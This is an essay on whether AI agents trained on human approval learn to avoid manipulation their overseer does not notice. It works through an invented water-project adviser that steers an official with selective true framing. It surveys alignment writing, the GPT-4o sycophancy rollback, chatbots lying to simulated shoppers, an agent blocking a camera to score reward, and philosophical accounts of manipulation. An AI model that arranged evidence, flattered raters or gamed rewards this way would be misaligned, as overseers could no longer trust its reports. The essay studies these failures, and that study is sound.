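# Whether an AI agent can learn to avoid manipulation that its overseer fails to notice

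## The agent, the overseer and the feedback between them

Developers often train an AI system by having people rate what it produces, then adjusting the system to produce more of what was rated well. The person or group whose judgments train and direct the system is its overseer. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have proposed agents that only do what their overseer would approve of. They expect such an agent not to manipulate the overseer, since the overseer would object. But people often fail to notice manipulation when it works, and an overseer who doesn't notice it has no reason to give a low rating.

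Suppose a water authority has money either to reline its leaking mains or to build a new reservoir. An AI adviser reads the engineering studies and writes a report. The overseer, an official at the authority, reads it, picks a project and rates the adviser's work. The adviser, rightly or wrongly, favours the reservoir. It could give the cost, yield and main risk of each project and explain its preference. It could crudely flatter the official by writing that only someone of rare vision would see the reservoir's merits. Or it could open with last summer's drought, quote the reservoir's price per household per month but the relining's price as a lump sum, and put the history of reservoir overruns in an annex. Every sentence in this third report is true, and the overseer picks the reservoir believing that she reached the decision on her own.

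### How an approval-directed agent chooses

The usual starting point is *Approval directed agents*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, who oversees an agent, Arthur. For each possible action a, Arthur estimates the rating R(a), from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)].

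Hugh doesn't have to rate anything for this to work, as long as Arthur can make a good guess at what he would say. For a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, Christiano phrases this as the question of how good Hugh would say an action is if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to think. The condition that Hugh understands the situation is easy to overlook, but most of the problems with unnoticed manipulation stem from it.

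An agent that pursues an outcome picks whichever action it expects to achieve that outcome, whatever anyone thinks of the action. A chess program of this kind plays the moves it expects to win, while an approval-directed program plays the moves that its overseer, Hugh, thinks are good. If Hugh is a mediocre player, the program will miss some brilliant moves. Christiano accepts this limitation. Arthur, the agent, acts only where an action looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can perform. Christiano hopes to raise that limit by letting the imagined Hugh think for longer or consult assistants and computers. In return, he expects milder failures. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the result should be a listless agent, whereas a badly specified goal could produce an agent that works against its users and hides the problem.

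Arthur maximises his expected rating, so his choices depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh should have rated driving onto a collapsing bridge far lower than turning back from a safe one.

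Following a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) distinguishes this design from an agent that treats a high rating as the outcome to bring about. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for training approval-directed agents.) An agent that maximises the score a human will later give has a reason to manipulate the human. An approval-directed agent asks the human to rate each plan before it has affected her, and she would presumably give a plan to brainwash her a low score.

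No human overseer could evaluate every plan the agent considers. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and a useful AI system would consider many more. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for its overseer, and Demski worried about what would happen when the substitute's evaluations differed from the real overseer's.

### What "act-based" and "corrigible" mean

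Christiano, again on Arbital, used the term "act-based" for approval-directed agents, imitation learners and narrow value learners. An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, while a narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer it to take. All three kinds of agent work from the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. A chess player may want to castle now, keep the bishop, win the game, earn respect for winning and live a fulfilling life. Act-based agents work from preferences closer to the first of these, though Christiano admitted he could not say exactly where the important line falls.

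An act-based system still takes longer-range instructions into account. An exchange on Arbital gives the example of a user who tells the system to paint all the cars pink. The system treats this as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and getting the cars pink is one of several considerations the user would apply to each step. Likewise, the water official may care a great deal about supply in 2050, but an act-based adviser goes by what she wants from this report.

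Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* records that the meaning of "act-based" has changed. The term once meant a simple agent that tries to do the same kind of thing a human would do. Most people who use it now mean an agent that serves someone's short-term preferences on reflection, or what that person would want to happen next if they had a long time to think about it. A commenter there compares the move a chess program initially rates best with the move it chooses after a long search. The change in meaning matters for the water official because she likes the report that opens with the drought at first glance, but might not after a week with the annex.

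An overseer's short-term preferences usually include one about the agent itself. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, wrote that he wanted AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour, make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and keep effective control of his resources. He calls an agent with these properties corrigible. Other writers often use the word for something narrower, such as an AI that lets people switch it off. Christiano's act-based agent also switches off when the overseer presses the button, simply because the overseer prefers it to.

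An adviser corrigible in this broad sense would want the official to know about the overruns. But the definition of an act-based agent does not guarantee that it is corrigible. Dai points out that such an agent can correctly learn that the user currently wants it to be corrigible and still go wrong if it misjudges what the user would want on reflection.

### How ratings become behaviour

Christiano's rule describes an ideal. In practice, the best-known way to train a system on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text and train it on good examples of questions with answers until it reliably answers questions.

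Next, the developers ask people to compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how good it is. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. Suppose overseers prefer the water report with the drought opening to the plain report three times out of four. The reward model will then learn to score it about 1.1 points higher, because a gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% preference. The comparisons don't record why the overseers preferred one report to the other.

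In the last stage, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want, and that optimizing it too strongly produces answers that score well without being good. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part rewards answers that a program can check, as in much of mathematics, but no program can check whether an official has received a fair account of two water projects.

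OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of such ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The flattery was crude, but the model still passed the usual pre-release checks and reached a huge number of people.

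A model trained this way also differs from Arthur. Arthur predicts ratings and acts on the predictions, whereas RLHF strengthens whatever tendencies earned high scores during training, and the resulting model need not contain any prediction of what the overseer would say. Christiano saw a version of this problem. He noted that agents that maximised reported approval in test cases need not do so elsewhere, much as humans do not reliably maximise their number of descendants. Whether examples alone could define an approval-directed agent was one of his three biggest concerns, though he was "cautiously optimistic" about it.

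### What a rating measures

The overseer's actual approval is the rating she gives, based on what she knows and what the agent has led her to believe. Her informed approval is the rating she would give if she had an accurate account of what the action does and why the agent chose it. Some invented scores out of ten for the water reports show how much the two can differ.

| Report | Actual approval | Informed approval |
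| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 7 | 7 |
| Crude flattery | 3 | 2 |
| Arranged evidence | 9 | 2 |

An adviser that maximises the overseer's actual approval arranges the evidence to win it, while one that maximises informed approval reports the evidence plainly. Flattery does worse than these strategies under either objective, so an overseer who sees the adviser give up flattery cannot tell which kind of approval it is maximising.

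In Christiano's rule, Hugh understands the situation, so the rule aims at something like informed approval. The ratings people give in training are all actual approval. (When Christiano writes of a person's "actual" preferences, he usually means the ones she would reach on reflection, which is closer to informed approval.) Informed approval is not simple to define, either. Christiano notes that very long reflection might change what the overseer cares about, which is one reason he asks for a few hours of thought and not a thousand years.

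The timing of ratings also matters, because an overseer who rates an action before seeing its effects relies on expectations that the agent may have shaped. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products, with a larger language model playing the shopper and giving the ratings. They scored the real benefit to the shopper as −1 for a purchase that lacked a required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. When the shopper gave ratings at the end of the conversation, before learning how the purchase turned out, satisfaction rose steadily through training while the real benefit fell below zero. One chatbot assured a shopper that two products met a requirement for 8K resolution when neither did. Simulated shoppers may be easier to fool than people, so the experiment is better evidence of what this training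 encourages than of how often real customers would be misled.

Liang and colleagues argue for a version of waiting for the outcome before giving feedback. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, warn that an agent rewarded for outcomes can gain by interfering with how those outcomes look. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent that planned over many steps blocked the camera with one box and then scored twice. They prefer to train the agent one step at a time on an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be, with no reward from later results. They acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think that a single action will turn out well.

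The water adviser's report is a single action of that sort, so a forecast alone would not protect the official. Hindsight might not help her much either. A few years later, she will probably be satisfied if the reservoir works. She never sees the relined mains she could have paid for instead, so she could give the report that steered her a good rating both at the time and in hindsight.

Manipulation is harder to identify here than the example suggests. The report that opens with the drought contains no false sentences, and any report has to put something first and choose some unit for the costs, so we need an account of how this one differs from ordinary good writing. We also need to know whether the official's ratings can teach the adviser not to manipulate her, or only not to get caught, if she always marks down flattery but never marks down the arranged evidence.

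## The claim that a helpful agent will not manipulate because its overseer would object

In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano briefly argues that an approval-directed agent would not manipulate its overseer. Such an agent represents what people want by their answers to questions of the form "how happy would you be if I did a?", where a is an action. If the agent is considering an action precisely because it would manipulate the user or stop her from correcting the system, Christiano thinks it should not be hard to predict that she would object. The action then gets a low rating and the agent does something else. Nobody has to write a rule against manipulation, and the agent doesn't need a detailed model of the user's values, because even a rough one would include her desire not to be lied to.

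Four premises support this conclusion. Christiano gives the first three in some form. He does not state the fourth, but without it the argument does not cover manipulation that goes unnoticed.

1. The agent judges an action by how the overseer would answer a question about it, and not by the reaction that the action would produce in her.
2. The overseer would object to being manipulated.
3. The agent can predict her objection, because judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than devising the plan.
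4. The prediction stays right in cases where the overseer's own rating would be wrong.

### Asking before the action takes effect

An agent can change people's reactions, so it matters whether it asks about an action or measures the reaction to it. Abram Demski explained this in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) using an older problem called wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task.

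If an agent acts to maximise the reward it predicts it will receive, and it can reach the machinery that issues the reward, its best plan may be to tamper with that machinery. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent score each plan with its current utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. A plan to rewrite the function so that every outcome gets the highest score then scores badly, because it achieves nothing by the current function. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading.

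The hard problem arises when an agent maximises how much a human likes its plan, because it can then raise its score by manipulating the human without changing its own code. Demski suggests that approval-directed agents use the same approach as before, but judge plans by the approval of the human as she is today instead of by the current function.

The overseer's objection prevents manipulation only if the agent predicts the rating she would give without being manipulated. Suppose the water adviser instead predicts the rating that the official will give later, and assigns probability p to her being brainwashed by then. Without brainwashing, she would rate brainwashing 0.1 and a plain report 0.9. After brainwashing, she would reverse the two ratings. Brainwashing then has an expected rating of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is 0.1 + 0.8p, while the plain report has 0.9 − 0.8p. Brainwashing has the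 higher expected rating whenever p is above one half, so the adviser has a reason to do whichever it already expects to do. If the adviser predicts how she would rate the proposal supposing that it was never carried out, p is zero and the plain report gets the higher rating. Developers can approximate this by collecting ratings of proposed actions before any are carried out.

The protection is weaker for an adviser that acts only by sending messages. If the official judges a proposed report by reading it, she has already read about the drought on the first page and seen the reservoir's price per household per month, so the report has affected her before she can judge it. She would instead need a description of the report's effect, such as "this ordering makes you much more likely to choose the reservoir, and you won't notice why", from someone who knew this and was willing to tell her.

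### Whether the overseer would object

Most people would turn down a proposal if they were told it would manipulate them. But a commenter on *Corrigibility* points out that people sometimes want someone to modify their behaviour, as when they wish they were better at sticking to a diet. A dieter might welcome pressure that she would resent from a car dealer, so an agent can't assume that people would object to every attempt to change their minds.

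The claim has a bigger problem when the overseer and the person being influenced are different people. Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* notes that writers usually describe Christiano's scheme as corrigible to the user, when a real system would serve some combination of the preferences of the user, the developer and perhaps government agencies. For example, a dam-building company might supply the water adviser and do all the rating. The official would object to the drought report if she understood it, but the company might welcome it. The premise that the overseer would object holds best when the agent is trained on ratings from the person it might manipulate, or at least from someone who takes that person's side.

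### Whether the agent can predict the objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, suggested that Christiano's sense of what is easy to predict was very anthropocentric. Humans may find it obvious that someone would object to a plan, but a very different mind may not. Christiano disagreed. He wrote that answering "is agent X being misled?" from a description of a proposed course of action is objectively a fairly easy prediction problem compared with coming up with a strategic deception.

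This seems right for an agent that deceives on purpose. Suppose an adviser quotes a monthly price for the reservoir and a lump sum for the relining *because* the official will then misjudge the costs. It must already have worked out what she will believe and how that differs from the truth, so it has everything it needs to answer Christiano's question. But a system can also produce a manipulative report without working any of this out. If reports with dramatic openings happened to score well in training, training will have made such openings more common, and the adviser may never have represented their effect on the official. The comparison between judging a deception and devising one doesn't help in this case, because no one devised the deception.

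Christiano also expected the problem to shrink as AI improves. A smarter agent is less likely to mispredict its overseer, so if fairly modest systems predict people well enough to be corrigible, more capable ones should too. He also expected developers to see plenty of evidence about this well before anyone built a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than humans, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that the principle would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being something the agent explicitly considers and might reinterpret.

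He cautioned that the discussion mostly applies to the kinds of cases the agent encountered in training. For other cases, he thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. That remedy is less promising for unnoticed manipulation than for most failures, because somebody has to recognise a failure before they can label it. An official who cannot see what is wrong with the drought report won't be able to pick it out as a training example.

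### When the overseer's own rating would be wrong

The official would give crude flattery a low rating anyway, so ordinary feedback already discourages it. Christiano's argument adds protection only when she would miss the manipulation. Its value therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that the agent's prediction is accurate even when her rating would be wrong.

In the invented scores for the water reports, the arranged evidence scored 9 for actual approval and 2 for informed approval. If an adviser predicts actual approval, greater intelligence only makes it better at finding reports that score 9. To avoid manipulating the official, the adviser has to predict the informed rating of 2, which the official never gave and would not give without help.

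Christiano's question, "how happy would you be if I did a?", leaves open how much the overseer knows about a. The official is very happy if a is the report as it appears on her desk, but not if a includes what the adviser knows about the report's effect on her.

Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean the ones a person would hold on reflection. He explained in a discussion with Dai that users often can't tell whether they are in control, so it makes little sense to define their preference for being in control by what they would say on the spot. A preference for being well informed has the same problem, since an official who has been misled will probably say that she is well informed.

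Dai objected that the phrase "short-term preferences" was vague, and that it seemed to cover very narrow preferences when Christiano argued that his agents would be safe but much broader ones when he argued that they could compete with other AI systems. Christiano agreed that the wording was confusing but thought he had not confused the concepts themselves in *Corrigibility*.

What the argument establishes depends heavily on whether it refers to elicited preferences (what people say when asked) or reflective ones. Christiano claims in *Corrigibility* that if people are on average unhappy with how corrigible a well-meaning act-based agent is, then by construction the agent is mistaken about their preferences. With reflective preferences, this is close to a definition. An adviser that manipulates the official has misjudged what she would want on reflection, whether or not she ever finds out.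 But a definition can't show that any training process will produce an adviser that judges this correctly. With elicited preferences, there is a familiar training process, which is to collect ratings. But the official likes the drought report, so by that standard the adviser has made no mistake.

Reflective preferences also give an agent more leeway. One commenter under Dai's list imagines an AI advising its user against an action because she would prefer a different one if she thought for longer. This could be good advice. But an adviser convinced that the official would choose the reservoir after long reflection might treat the drought opening as a quick way to get her there. A commenter on *Corrigibility* sketches an agent that aims at what people would want if they knew everything relevant. Deceiving people into wanting something wouldn't count as a success for this agent, but the commenter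 finds it unclear whether it might tell "noble lies".

*Stable Pointers to Value II* uses an example to show why it is hard to get from actual to informed approval by adding more data. Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges by showing it examples. If the system learns to recognise bridge-building from camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The developers can add examples with a television in front of the camera and label them as failures, but they can't think of every such trick in advance.

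They might then let the system learn a model of the physical world and teach it which states of that world count as building a bridge. The system should now reject the television because it produces no physical bridge. However, people labelled the examples, so "whatever the people labelled as a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as "a bridge" does. More examples can't separate the two ideas, since nobody can label the same example both a success and a failure.

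The official's ratings have this problem in a worse form. "What she rates highly" fits all of her ratings, including those where she missed something, which "what she would rate highly if she knew everything" does not fit. An adviser that learns from these ratings could easily learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to manipulate. Demski suggests also asking people to classify made-up examples, including worlds in which nobody is there to label bridges. To do that, people would have to understand the AI's internal models, which Demski considers a large problem of its own.

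### The judge inside the agent

Demski saw two main difficulties with approval-directed agents: knowing whether to trust the learned model of human evaluation, and making the agents competitive with systems that plan ahead. Both get worse once the agent searches hard for good plans.

A learned stand-in for the overseer will make some mistakes, and a search for the highest-rated plan tends to find them. Suppose the stand-in rates one plan in a thousand far higher than the overseer would if given an accurate account of it. An agent that considers five plans will rarely come across such an error, but one that considers 10,000 will come across about ten and, because it picks the highest-rated plan, will probably pick one of them. The commenter who wondered about noble lies makes this point about uncertain estimates in general and recommends that the agent use a pessimistic estimate of each plan's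 value, close to the worst case. This would make the agent wary of strange plans, but it might not help with the drought report, which looks like thousands of other competent reports and gives the stand-in no obvious reason to be uncertain.

The other difficulty is the overseer's limited understanding. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI that learns the way the human brain does, gives the example of an AI inventing new nanotechnology. The AI might consider whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer would not understand this made-up phrase, so even an accurate model of the overseer would not help the AI decide.

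Byrnes presents this as a limit on what the agent can achieve, but it also limits how well the stand-in can guard against manipulation. If the official doesn't know that a monthly price feels smaller than a lump sum, a perfect copy of her wouldn't know it either, and would approve the drought report for the same reasons she does. To catch the manipulation, the stand-in would have to know more about her weaknesses than she does while still caring about the same things. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human can understand, arguing that even a very unfamiliar concept must have come from concepts that are easier to follow. That would let the stand-in judge more plans, but the agent can arrange the evidence in an explanation just as it can in a report.

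### Pride in honesty

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's training scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, would work very well. He still thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may have some merit, because some people already behave a little like them.

Byrnes's example is Alex, who takes pride in being honest. Byrnes proposes that this pride comes from Alex greatly admiring at least one person who values honesty. He calls this person Hugh, after the overseer in Christiano's essay. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Hugh would be impressed later, once the trick had worked. But Alex imagines Hugh's reaction as soon as he thinks of the plan, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. So the plan feels bad and Alex tends to drop it. Byrnes attributes this feeling to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothetical part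 of the brain's innate reward system that makes it pleasant to think that people we admire think well of us.

Because the imagined Hugh exists in Alex's mind, he knows everything Alex knows about the plan, including that it is a trick, which a real overseer might not. His reaction is therefore much closer to informed approval than anything the real Hugh could provide. If an AI system had a judge like this with the right standards, it would avoid manipulation that its overseer could never have spotted.

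Byrnes acknowledges that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if other considerations outweighed his discomfort. Alex also relies on his beliefs about Hugh's values, which could be wrong. A commenter asked what would happen if the imagined approval differed from what is actually good, since no feedback would correct it. Unlike admirers of Jesus or a cartoon character, Alex can ask Hugh whether he has understood him correctly, but Hugh's answers will only help with behaviour that Hugh knows about. If Alex has come to think that misleading people with true statements is honest, and nobody notices him doing it, nothing will change his mind.

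Byrnes answered that the post contained no plan for making AI safe. He added that if a few people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever find out, then brains are capable of it, and researchers can try to learn how. This is a reasonable argument that the kind of motive Christiano needs can exist, but it doesn't explain how to train an AI system to have it.

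In July 2026 Byrnes returned to the question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, and was less optimistic about learning honesty from an admired person. In the post, an imaginary pessimist observes that when Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A very capable AI could come up with lies that were wildly unlikely to be caught, and then nothing would hold it back. An imaginary optimist replies that Byrnes worries about getting caught even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, yet is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. To the optimist, this looks more like pride in being honest and correct than fear of disapproval. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

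Byrnes doubts that approval is the right way to teach an AI honesty. Whenever Hugh approves of an AI's behaviour, he expresses approval, but the behaviour may not always involve honesty. Byrnes also expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty, because how the AI comes across is what predicts the other person's immediate reaction. The likely result is an AI that seeks status and will lie to get it. He would rather start from a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things, which he thinks can grow into pride in sharing the truth. He traces his own scrupulousness about honesty to this motive. His approach gives up on Christiano's hope that an agent would learn to be honest simply because its overseer wants it to be.

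### How honest people are when nobody can check

Economists have run many experiments on how much people's honesty depends on the chance of getting caught. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 72 studies with more than 32,000 subjects in 43 countries. In each study, people privately observed a random outcome, such as the roll of a die, and reported it for a payment that depended on the report. The researchers could not tell whether any particular person had lied, but they could tell how honest a group had been by comparing its reports with how often each outcome should occur.

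Subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die pays a dollar for each spot, reporting honestly earns $3.50 on average and always claiming a six earns $6, so giving up three-quarters of the difference means earning about $4.10. The pattern held when the stakes were 500 times higher and when subjects made the choice up to 50 times.

To find out why, Abeler and colleagues wrote down 22 models of what might motivate people and ran new experiments, with over 1,600 subjects, to rule some of them out. In one experiment, subjects drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws paid the higher amount. The share of people who lied was almost 30 percentage points greater with the 60% urn. If people simply disliked lying, the percentage should not have affected those who drew the lower amount. But a claim to have drawn the higher amount is more believable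 when most people really do draw it, so lying does less damage to a person's reputation. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could see the true result, and subjects exaggerated significantly less.

Concern for reputation doesn't fully explain the results either. Most models in which people care only about seeming truthful predict that everybody will give the same report, but in nearly all the experiments some people gave each of the possible reports, including the ones that paid least. The only models that fitted all the results combined a preference for being honest with one for being seen as honest, or worked in a very similar way. In the version that Abeler and colleagues fitted to the data, lying reduces a person's utility by one amount proportional to the money gained and another proportional to how likely it looks that she lied.

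These results support Byrnes's claim that people can be honest when they could get away with lying. They also suggest that the pessimist in his dialogue was partly right, since people lied more when their lies were harder to detect. The experiments don't show where the subjects' honesty came from, so they can't show that approval taught people to be honest, let alone that it would teach an AI system to be. They also tested only outright lying. Someone who rolls a two and reports a five knows that she has lied, but the water adviser can get the result it wants without saying anything false.

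## How manipulation differs from informing and persuading

True information can be used to manipulate someone, but it can also help them decide. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of manipulation in which someone tells you about real, recent plane crashes because they want you not to fly. The adviser's drought report works in much the same way. But last summer's drought is relevant to a choice between water projects, and a friend who mentions that your airline has had three crashes this year may be doing you a favour.

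Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh for herself, and with coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. Manipulation itself is harder to define. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgment. Each of the main accounts of manipulation explains only some of these tactics well.

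### Influence that bypasses reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason works best for subliminal advertising, but taken strictly, the definition covers almost nothing else. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people often suppose, a message flashed too quickly to notice could make you buy a Coke without your thinking about it at all, and nearly everyone would call that manipulation. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about what to do, and the water official thinks hard about the drought report.

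On a looser version, any influence is manipulative if it brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. That covers the drought opening, because a vivid memory of last summer will probably sway the official more than it should. But it also covers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, even when smokers learn nothing new from them, and dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer little evidence of what the candidate is like on an ordinary day. Few people would call either manipulation. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but working out which ones is close to the question we started with.

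The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, in which a manipulator uses the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. The manipulator deliberately interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the official, who reasons conscientiously from what the adviser gave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes a gap here too, because philosophers distinguish many kinds of reasons and Renzo needs to specify which ones the manipulator interferes with.

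The adviser could reply that every report has to put something first. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, make the same argument about surgeons. A surgeon describing an operation has to give its 90% survival rate, its 10% fatality rate, or both in some order. Some evidence suggests that patients who hear the survival rate are more likely to choose the operation. If some framing is unavoidable, why would it be manipulative to pick one on purpose?

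Noggle answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Jones can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't mean he may deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The adviser likewise has to choose some order, but this doesn't excuse choosing the one that will steer the official. It also didn't have to quote one project's price per month and the other's as a lump sum.

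### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996) proposed in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. Deception is then a special case that targets beliefs. On this account, the model manipulator is Iago, who ruins Othello with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational jealousy. The account also explains what is wrong with the drought report, which may leave the official with no false beliefs but keeps her attention on last summer and off the overruns.

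Philosophers who favor this account disagree about whose standards apply. In Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the state is actually faulty. If an adviser sincerely but mistakenly believes that last summer's drought is the most important fact about the decision, it does not manipulate the official by Noggle's standard, though it may by Hanna's.

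Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation is always trickery. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day isn't tricking the parent, who knows what the teenager wants and why the requests keep coming. Cases like this suggest that manipulation is a kind of pressure, weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it and could say no, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Pressure doesn't work as a full definition, though, because Iago manipulates Othello mostly without it. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

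Several philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. That covers more of the ten tactics but leaves open what the two have in common. Noggle's latest answer, from 2025, is that both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgment. This may not hold for nagging, since a parent who buys the phone may have sensibly decided that a quiet house is worth the money.

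Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think it is a mistake to search for a definition of manipulation. Cohen thinks cases of manipulation resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. The lack of a definition need not prevent an AI system from learning to recognise manipulation, because machine learning systems routinely learn categories that nobody can define, such as chairs, provided that people can recognise the examples they label.

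### Hidden influence and careless influence

The most influential view in writing about technology is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes it as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Influence is covert if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The drought report fits this view well, since the official thinks she reached the decision on her own.

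Researchers still define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The researchers tested an interface that discloses manipulation to people while they talk to a manipulative AI, and measured how far their beliefs shifted. Good arguments also shift beliefs, so such a measure is most informative when the experimenters already know that the AI has a hidden objective.

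Some manipulation seems to happen openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Janice may fully understand what he is doing. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, a marketing expert who starts to see advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

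Klenk also has an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice or Zaire. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a buyer a more expensive model by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see it. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, he manipulates her only if she fails to notice what he is doing, although he does the same thing either way. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend on the wrong person, the buyer rather than the salesman. A defender of the hidden view could say that *attempting* to hide an influence is enough, which answers the salesman case but not the case of Janice's father.

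Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method shows her any reasons she has for doing so. Zaire's advertisers, for example, may or may not show her a reason to have a child, but they chose the advertisements because they expected them to sell. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because readers were picturing lazy manipulators, while many manipulators plan with great care.

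Under this very broad account, a parent manipulates a toddler by turning toothbrushing into a game with no thought of teaching her why teeth need brushing. Klenk accepts results like this because he doesn't use "manipulation" to imply wrongdoing, and he allows that coercion may be a form of it too. A trainer who adopted his definition would still have to decide which manipulation to penalise. Strangely, the definition also makes the water adviser's plain report manipulative if the adviser wrote it to win the official over and would have written a different kind of report had that worked better. The same report, word for word, would not be manipulative if the adviser cared about showing her the reasons.

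### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues wanted to describe manipulation in terms that engineers could measure in an AI system. They identified four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, but did not settle on a definition.

The first is an incentive, which an AI system has if influencing people increases its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. The system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from a decision to the reward. For the water adviser, one such path goes from the report to the official's beliefs and on to her rating. But the same path exists for an honest adviser that persuades her with good evidence. Similarly, a program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what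 students believe about maths, and would be useless if it ignored that incentive. Carroll and colleagues still expect such incentives to explain a large share of the manipulation that AI systems learn. They think that systems trained on human approval probably have an incentive to get it by any means available, unless something constrains them. For example, language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because that tone won over the people rating them.

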